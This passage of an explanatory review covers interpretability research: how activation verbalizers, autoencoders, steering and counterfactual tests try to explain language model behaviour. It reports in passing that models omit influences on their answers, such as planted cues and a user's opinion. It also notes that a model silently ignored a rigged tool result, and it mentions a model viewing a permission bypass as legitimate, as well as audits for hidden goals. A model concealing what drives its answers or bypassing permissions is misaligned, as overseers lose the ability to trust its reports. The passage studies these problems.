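where z is the verbalizer's description of h and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. To judge the result, they compare this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The main training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions and penalizes it for moving too far from its initial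 style.

The verbalizer's output often reads like an imagined context. For example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of this line included a rabbit, but also a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with rhymes, neither of which was in the prompt.

These inventions resemble a reconstructed input. We can test a reconstructed input by running the model on it, but testing a description depends on a second network that was trained together with the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description needn't explain what the activation does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without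 describing its contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain many false claims about the input. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical work that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods.

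### Checking descriptions by experiment

One such check used a prompt edit. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the English prompt that led Claude to reply in Russian left the Russian reply unchanged. The descriptions fit this result, since they mentioned Russian even at tokens before "vodka". An activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so "vodka" couldn't have been the source of those mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

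The edit doesn't show that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which the descriptions suggested. The later discovery of faulty training data is better evidence, because the researchers had predicted what kind of error they would find. No edit to the prompt could have revealed that error directly.

The rhyme experiment intervened in the network. The researchers rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

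Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then steered the model by adding a scaled version of Δ to its activation at the end of the first line:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out strange, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited description didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme at all. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

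Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized rather than rewarded. Steering with the difference made odd numbers more common, and did so more effectively than a random vector.

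Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the activation could just as well represent the instructions, or a tendency toward a certain output. Steering would have an effect in the same direction in each case. The experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but not what the activation represents.

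A sparse autoencoder can sometimes provide an independent check on these descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. Sparse autoencoder analysis supported this, since a direction associated with numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. Changing the tool's output to other numbers could show whether the model ignored the tool, but not whether it calculated the answer before or after using it.

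### Comparing descriptions with the input text

An accurate description could still contain only what anyone could learn by reading the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested this for two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a new prompt without special training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, the same kind of model answered from the original text alone.

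| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than answering from the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, which should be possible because different prompts give different activations. Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the activations at all positions, the average score was again 64%. LIT may therefore have done little more than recover the prompt and then answer from general knowledge.

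To find out which model the answers came from, the researchers trained Llama on the lives of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games. The verbalizers had not been trained on these facts, and neither method answered any questions about them correctly. The researchers then did the opposite. They trained the verbalizer on invented people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because each topic had at most ten possible answers. Even so, the verbalizer must have supplied them, since the other model had not been trained on the invented facts.

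There is more favorable evidence for natural language autoencoders, which these experiments didn't include. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer the historical period of a book, the age group of a blogger or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

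So the descriptions contained something that Qwen had not been able to report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model could have found the same clues without looking inside the network. The verbalizer may also have made some of the inferences itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying limitation of their method, because a verbalizer is a full language model and could describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

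### Reducing the errors

In autumn 2026, several groups tried to make descriptions of activations more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) first measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one case, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

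These percentages overstate how many claims are false, because a true claim about the model's plans would also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention those plans. Still, when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, which is worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training.

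They trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description correctly places it on the east–west line. This rules out two of the four possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the description helps the reconstructor decide between them.

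The table shows the share of unsupported or contradicted claims for each method.

| Model under study | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The new descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, though well over half of their claims still lacked support.

After the usual training, Bazzani and Mossing train the verbalizer with a direct reward for accuracy. A language model compares each description with the text and several possible continuations, rewarding specific claims that are correct and penalizing false ones. Fifty training steps with this reward made the claims about the text considerably more accurate. When the researchers instead used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, it described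 an announcement of a Korean language program as an "activity highlighting language or cultural contribution".

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) returns to reconstructed inputs. It trains one model to rebuild the source text from a single activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. Users can read this text to see where an answer came from. On summaries of medical cases, the method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three earlier methods. It gave the correct name in only 3%, against 1% to 9% for the earlier methods, so the main improvement was that it left out names it couldn't recover.

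Explanations that make fewer false statements about the text don't necessarily explain behavior better. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with lists of 31 multiple-choice questions, in which a black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had caused the mistake. A judge then read a description of the activation at the last square and tried to distinguish these mistakes from ordinary ones.

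The judge's score rose only in the first 100 steps of training, and none of the improvements to the method raised it further. One explanation is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing point out that this would fit Karvonen and colleagues' finding that such tools didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits.

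Describing the difference between two activations might be more informative than describing one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The expected word, here "queen", appeared in the descriptions in 80% to 87% of cases, and the subtracted word almost never did. They also described differences between a model and its retrained versions. A natural next step would be to apply the method to a prompt and its edited version, which could describe what the edit changed inside the network.

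### The five criteria for both kinds of explanation

The criteria for input counterfactuals have counterparts for mechanistic explanations, although the tests differ.

| Criterion | Input counterfactual | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the new input yields the stated output | changing the named part has the predicted effect |
| Proximity | the text changes little | few activations change, and by a normal amount |
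| Plausibility | the input could really occur | the internal state could arise from a real input |
| Actionability | users can often change the prompt | only people with access to the network can intervene |
| Multiplicity | different edits can all be correct | different accounts can fit equally well but contradict one another |

A change inside the network is valid in a weak sense if it produces the expected answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test for a stronger sense, in which the model must also calculate from the changed representation. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80%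 and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. The model was therefore calculating from the altered state, and the change didn't merely push it toward one answer.

This was a favorable case, because training had taught the models to write down their states. In more ordinary tasks, Shih and colleagues found that steering can be valid without being close or plausible. They gave Llama ten examples of English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the translations so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector at one layer still made the model translate. If the vector had recreated the model's normal state, patching in the activation from a prompt with correct examples should have worked too. But patching that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect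 of patching all the remaining layers. The steering vector was also 26 times as large as the typical difference between activations from the correct and shuffled prompts. In a similar test on Qwen, it was 77 times as large.

Like the loan applicant with the maximum score and employment, such a vector shows only that an extreme change is enough. Patching is more plausible because it uses activations from real runs, but it inserts them into a different run, and the resulting mixture might never occur with any real prompt.

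Explanations from inside the network are less actionable for customers of a commercial service, who can reword a prompt but can't inspect or change an activation. Developers can do both, and in the case of the Russian replies, they used the descriptions to find training data that they could correct. But these tools require a lot of computation. Training the autoencoder for a model with 27 billion parameters took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens of output.

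Multiplicity is a more serious problem for mechanistic explanations than for counterfactuals. Different edits can all be valid, as in the loan example, but two accounts of how a network calculates its answer may be incompatible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to check every explanation of a given type. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

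A network can calculate XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the results. To explain a network by the algorithm it uses, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and interpret what each neuron in it does. Alternatively, they start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interventions as its steps would.

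Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations. When they started from algorithms, two different algorithms passed the intervention tests with perfect scores, each at several places in the network. A researcher who stopped at the first explanation that passed would have had no reason to suspect there were others.

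Nobody can do such a complete search in a large language model, so we don't know how often this happens there. Larger networks have more possible circuits, but realistic tasks may also rule out more of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the behavior or allows people to control it. Researchers who want a single explanation would need to use stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test.

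## Testing whether an explanation predicts the effect of a new edit

When several explanations fit a model's past behavior, we can test which of them predicts what it will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) judge explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on changed inputs.

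In their example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, yet it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

### More than one flip

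The flip test for self-generated counterfactuals uses a single new input chosen by the model that is explaining itself, so the model can pass by making an extreme edit. Chen and colleagues' test uses several new inputs that the explainer doesn't choose, and the output stays the same on some of them. An explanation that names an irrelevant factor will therefore lead to wrong predictions.

Their procedure has four steps:

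1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model reads the explanation and writes up to ten related questions.
3. People decide what answer the explanation implies for each new question, and skip the question if it implies none.
4. The model answers the new questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

They then calculate two figures:

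precision = correct predictions / all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions that people could predict

Both are necessary because a very narrow explanation can be precise. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" applies to fewer questions than "humans do not eat meat".

On yes-or-no questions, the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was between 77% and 84%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering was no more precise than explanations they wrote afterward. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. In this study, how convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01), although the raters' opinions correlated with one another at 0.39.

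Precision alone gives explanations too much credit, since an observer might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore have each observer make two predictions, one with the explanation and one without. If A is the observer's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%.

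The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described patients, employees or other people, and the two in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%, corresponding to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

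Chance doesn't account for most of the remaining errors. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong answer. In the income-prediction task, this happened more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race or sex hardly mattered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not generally concealing a bias.

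### People gain confidence but little accuracy

Language models made all the predictions in that study, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

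The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead someone to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

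Explanations appeared to help language models much more. They raised the accuracy of a weaker model's predictions by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. However, on one type of question the weaker model had been right only 41% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing. The models could decline to predict, so part of the improvement may come from declining less often.

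No method was best for both models, and the results also depended on how the researchers changed the question. Some changes replaced a word with a near-synonym, others replaced "all" with "some", and others contradicted an assumption in the original. A high score may therefore reflect the choice of test questions as much as the quality of the explanations.

### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by adding a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and checking whether the model's answer changes when they remove it. Because the two prompts differ only in the cue, a change that chance can't explain supports the claim that the cue drove the answer. The model's explanation should mention the cue only in these cases, and in all of them.

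Models rarely mention such cues without special training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained them to do so in the reasoning they write before answering:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and again without it.
2. Show a second model the question with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
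3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to be open about the cue's influence. Keep a version that leads to a correct prediction.
4. Train the model to write reasoning that leads to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that doesn't.

They measured success by combining the share of influenced answers that the second model detected with the share of uninfluenced answers that it recognized as such:

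G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

An observer who always blames the cue scores zero, because the second share is zero.

Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In one example, a woman had eaten the donut her husband was saving, and the user thought this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning gave no sign that the user's opinion had affected its answer. After training, the model first argued in its reasoning that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's view.

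Hase and Potts also tried the method without cues, using related questions written by a language model, which for instance asked about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or replaced "most" with "least". Here training improved prediction accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The 35 points and the 2 points are on different scales, but other results also suggest that the skill was narrow. In two of the four datasets, the model's answers had become easier to predict even without its reasoning, so the gain there didn't come from better explanations. Training with cues didn't help with related questions, nor did training with related questions help with cues.

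The skill didn't even extend to all cues. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% with cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A model may therefore learn to report one familiar kind of influence without getting much better at explaining its behavior.

### Investigating behaviors that nobody planted

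CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, is a system that Karvonen and colleagues built to find unexpected behaviors in ordinary use and test what causes them. It works in four stages:

1. **Sampling.** The model under study responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior. It then writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single response, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
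3. **Investigation.** An agent, also based on Opus 4.6, runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and samples new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response. The result is the change in the behavior rate.
4. **Verification.** A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. To enter the evaluation, an investigation needs an average of at least 8 out of 10 over five ratings.

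Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results of the edits as established, not the explanations, though these are often compelling. They turn the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between, so claims are unlikely to be mislabeled by chance. The false claims are still somewhat plausible, because the agent had judged each of these edits worth trying.

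Further filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that change several things, and results that a second agent can't reproduce. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims.

Some of the investigations reveal causes that don't appear in the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random. The move didn't change how popular the show was, so an observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted that the model would keep choosing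 it.

### What the `randomNum` experiments support

A series of edits can establish much more than a single edit, as the full record for the animation script shows. Renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` reduced the error rate from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. The agent also tried other names and other changes.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| `max` and `min` (original) | 87% |
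| `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| `a` and `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Original names, function without the other code | 93% |
| Original names, comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, request to find bugs | 43% |

The first renaming alone supports the effect claim. A small complication is that the question for detecting the error also counts a response as error-free if it states no range, so some of the 29 other responses may have avoided the error by leaving the range out.

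The results with other names support the driver claim that the error came from a pair of names suggesting a range. Replacing either name nearly eliminated the error, so it depended on both cues, unlike in the French replies example, where either was enough. The long names `multiplier` and `offset` prevented the error nearly as well as `a` and `b`, so short names weren't the reason it went away. But the agent's report doesn't separate the meaning of the names from their unusual order. `upper` and `lower` also put the larger bound first, so it would be useful to test a version with `min` before `max`.

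The report is less careful about the request to find bugs. The error still occurred in 43% of responses with this request, so the report lists the hypothesis that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful as refuted. But the request halved the error rate, far more than chance would explain. An influence of this size falls between the thresholds for true and false claims, so it would not appear in the evaluation.

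None of these edits supports the process claim, which is that the names "override" Gemma's mathematical reasoning. The report bases this on Gemma's responses, which often trace each step of the calculation correctly and then give the wrong range. That contradiction in the text doesn't show what happened inside the network.

### Three tools and no gain

If a tool for reading activations can explain a behavior, its output should help someone predict which edits will change that behavior. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the prompt, the response and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had either no tool or one of the three, which it could use up to five times.

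The table gives the results for Gemma as AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

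No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. To check this result, the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, both with and without written reasoning, and with all the claims that the filters had removed. They also varied the number of tool calls and the number of token positions the predictor could read, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools still did not improve the predictions in any of these tests.

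The predictors did use the tools. For the `randomNum` error, the autoencoder's description of an activation included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor recognize that the names were misleading. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor noticed this when it had just the transcript. When it also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behavior.

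Such gains and losses roughly canceled out. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever the causal link between them. For 479 claims whose edit changed the behavior, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the descriptions that the predictor had requested. It found the causal link stated explicitly for only 3 claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens wasn't the main problem.

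Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they provided almost no information beyond what a reader could infer from the text.

### What the negative result covers

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude patching and steering because changing an activation can come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must forecast. The results are therefore not evidence against those methods. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

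Anyone who can run the model can check a claim by making the edit, so these questions don't require a tool. The researchers use them as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. They also selected behaviors whose causes a clean edit can reveal, and the tools might do better on other behaviors.

In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the company's reports on new models. The company might write in such a report that a model viewed bypassing a permission as a legitimate strategy. This claim doesn't mention an edit, but it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it viewed the bypass as wrong. The researchers think such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence when they rest on reading activations. They add that most case studies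 in these reports don't compare the tools with reading the transcript.

The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of fine-tuned models, where researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or keep a secret and an investigator tries to discover it. For a model trained to keep a word secret, a successful strategy was to read the activations just before its reply and look for concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Ordinary behaviors usually leave no such concept to find, because the word that caused the behavior is already in the prompt. The investigator needs to know which of the many words in the prompt mattered.

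Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are necessary for this. They described four behaviors from the autoencoder study to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 named it among its first three in 6 of 10. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. An investigator seeing a strange behavior for the first time doesn't have such a well-chosen description.

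### Training a model to predict its own behavior

The claims from CHIVE can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own response and a claim about how an edit would change the behavior, then trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples from investigations by Opus 4.6. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 examples from its own investigations, so its improvement couldn't come from imitating a stronger investigator.

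Both models became much better at judging claims from new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims they did slightly better, mainly where the mechanism behind the behavior was vague.

The training also helped with planted cues, although it included none. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of "yes" answers when removing the cue would have changed the model's answer, and the second is the share when it would not have. A perfect predictor would score 100% and 0%.

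| Model and type of cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in a multiple-choice question | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in a multiple-choice question | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the cue almost every time, and the larger model almost never did. Training made both better at identifying whether the cue had changed their answers, but the larger model still missed most cases in which a user's opinion had done so.

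This result is broader than Hase and Potts's, because the models had to handle thousands of different behaviors and the skill carried over to cues. But a yes-or-no answer helps only someone who already has an edit in mind. An explanation in the model's own words could identify a cause nobody had thought of, and the researchers also trained models to write such explanations.

Training made the larger model better at mentioning the planted cue in its explanations only when the cue had affected its answer. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus 4.8. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. For behaviors from new investigations, five other models used the explanations to judge claims about edits. Training made the explanations more useful to the weakest of these models but misled the strongest, which made better predictions from the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to propose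 specific edits confidently, but the edits were often wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues may have gotten a more favorable result because their task was simpler. Their models classified people by a handful of listed features, and an explanation could name the few that mattered. A prompt from a real conversation can contain hundreds of words that might have influenced the response.

### Privileged self-knowledge

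A model that predicts its own behavior well may have learned to do so only from examples, as an outside observer could. Privileged self-knowledge would be information about itself that an observer with the same evidence doesn't have. To test for it, researchers train two models on the same data about one of them. If that model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it probably has an additional source of information.

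The test comes from *Looking Inward* (2024) by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model could predict its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. But Karvonen and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when the question was about planted cues.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that Qwen3-8B could be trained to predict the effect of a cue on its own answers better than Llama 3.1 8B could. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict how Qwen would answer without it. Qwen's predictions were completely right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training, compared with 58% for Llama's. Qwen also did better than Llama at predicting how Qwen's output would change under activation patching (64% versus 54%).

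Karvonen and colleagues used the same two families of models, but trained them on CHIVE's claims. Each model learned from about 24,000 examples about either itself or the other model. Neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. They suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may appear only after the model has learned its general tendencies, which takes more data when the behaviors are so varied.

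Explanations in words seem to contain a little privileged information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped observers more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the replacements still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. The difference doesn't have to come from self-examination. A model that treats chest pain as the most important symptom is likely to diagnose patients accordingly and to mention chest pain when asked for a reason, whether or not it has any access to how it reached the diagnosis.

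Training on examples of a model's behavior creates a further difficulty, because it also changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's explanations keep up with such changes. In one experiment with planted cues, the researchers updated the training examples at every step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behavior and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations agreed better with its current behavior than with its behavior before training. When 60% or less matched, the explanations agreed poorly with both.

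A simple mechanism could explain why the advantage appears with planted cues and why these explanations keep up with changes in the model. A model can predict its answer without a hint by answering the question again and ignoring the hint. Another model doing this would get its own answer instead, and a model whose behavior has changed would get its new answer. This method is much less helpful for predicting how often a long response will contain a particular error, which could be why the advantage didn't appear with CHIVE's claims. Letting the models write a trial response to the edited prompt before each prediction would test this idea. If it is right, each model should then predict its own behavior better than the other model does.
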